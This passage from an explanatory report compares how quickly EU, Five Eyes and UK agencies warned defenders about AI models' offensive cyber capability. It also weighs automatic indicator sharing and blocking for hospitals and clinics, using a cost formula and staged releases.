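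| Source | Published | Time after CERT-EU |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-EU | Around 21 April | – |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | 22 June | About two months |
| ENISA | July | At least ten weeks |

CERT-EU had two advantages over the Five Eyes agencies. It could publish without the agreement of several governments, while they needed six signatures from five countries. CERT-EU's staff had already spent weeks building and testing their own AI tool for finding flaws, so they could describe from experience what such tools do.

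The EU's response teams had ENISA's draft by 8 May, less than three weeks after CERT-EU's post. They and several advisory groups got a nearly final version under embargo on 18 or 19 June, and ENISA published its advice at least 12 days later. National teams could begin preparing in May, but a hospital that relied on ENISA's public advice would have started about two months later.

How much this matters depends on when attackers get similar models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most attackers would have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. AISI found that the best open-weight model in its tests, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap is counted from April, a comparable open-weight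 model would arrive between August and November. On that estimate, CERT-EU's readers had about four to seven months to prepare, the Five Eyes' readers two to five, and ENISA's one to four.

This is a rough estimate, because AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models older than Mythos Preview. ENISA expected open-weight models to catch up in nine to 12 months, and CERT-EU thought the most advanced exploitation skills would remain with closed models for longer. Even a month is enough to disconnect an unnecessary server from the internet, but replacing an old booking system or changing how a hospital approves patches can easily take longer than the whole period.

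The next strategic warning came much faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre released *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the same day AISI published its Zero Energy result. The centre advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had already consulted the centre when building its harder test networks.

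Publishing on the same day removed only the last part of the delay. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the test, on 3 September, 89 days earlier. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. Some of the 89 days went on careful testing, which made the warning more credible. An institute that tested models before their release could give the same warning on the day they came out.

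### Which warnings can still arrive in time

Different kinds of warning describe things that last for different lengths of time, and whether a warning arrives in time often depends more on that lifetime than on the length of the campaign. If an attacker changes servers every six hours, a server address that takes a day to arrive is too late to protect anyone, even if the campaign goes on for a month.

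| Kind of warning | What makes it out of date | Rough time available | Can it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | The attacker changes the address or file | Hours to days | Only if software sends and applies it |
| Behavioural | The attacker changes methods | Months or longer | Yes for long campaigns; otherwise for the next one |
| Strategic | The capability reaches attackers | Months | Yes, if organisations start preparing at once |

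A behavioural warning about a six-hour campaign will nearly always arrive too late for that campaign, because an analyst needs time to understand what happened. It can still arrive in time for the next one if the attacker reuses the same methods.

A late tactical warning can still help a company search its old logs if it has kept them. Spies using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly delete logs after 90. A company that received the right server address after 400 days could not find out how the spies had got in, because the logs from that time were gone. Keeping logs for longer costs money, but it makes slow warnings from abroad more useful.

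### Letting machines share and block

A six-hour campaign rarely leaves time for someone at each hospital to read a warning and approve a block. One answer is to let software do both. Unit 42 recommends automatically patching critical flaws on internet-facing systems and using software that isolates a machine as soon as it behaves suspiciously. Sharing could also be automated. One hospital's software would detect an attack and send the server's address, and software at thousands of other hospitals would block it within seconds.

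Mistakes would spread just as fast. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software detect new attack methods. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimates that it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals and airlines around the world cancelled appointments and flights. A bad indicator could spread through the same kind of automatic system, although this update was not a shared indicator. Griffioen and colleagues also found that blocking the IP addresses in free feeds can cut off large numbers of harmless sites, because many websites may share one address.

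Whether to block automatically depends on what the block would interrupt. Let p be the chance that an indicator is wrong, q the chance that this particular attacker would otherwise break in, B the cost of a break-in and H the cost of a mistaken block. Blocking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × q × B > p × H, so p < qB / (qB + H).

An example with invented figures shows why one rule for all indicators would be a mistake. Suppose a clinic has a one in 1,000 chance of a break-in that would cost €500,000, so qB is €500. If a mistaken block would only stop staff from visiting an obscure website, at a cost of €2,000, the clinic should accept indicators that are wrong up to 20 per cent of the time. If the blocked address belongs to the laboratory that sends the clinic's blood test results, a mistaken block might cost €200,000, and the limit falls to about 0.25 per cent.

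A clinic could let its software automatically block any outside address that its computers have not contacted in the past month, but require a person to approve any block on the laboratory, the payroll provider or other essential services. Each automatic block should expire after a day or two unless somebody renews it. These rules would also limit the damage from planted indicators, since an attacker trying to disrupt the clinic would want those essential services blocked.

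The operator of a sharing system can further limit the effect of mistakes by releasing indicators in stages. For example, a system with 5,000 members could send each new indicator to 50 of them, to 500 more after 15 minutes, and to the rest 15 minutes later. If the first group reports a problem before the second release, the mistake affects 50 members instead of 5,000. In a six-hour campaign, the half-hour delay reduces protection by at most about 8 percentage points, while waiting for staff to arrive in the morning could eliminate it entirely.

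Automatic patching is riskier than blocking an address, because a faulty patch can be difficult to undo. Small clinics' software suppliers may already have accepted that risk for them. The clinics have nobody on duty at night to approve a block or a patch, so an automatic update may be the only form in which a warning reaches them before morning.
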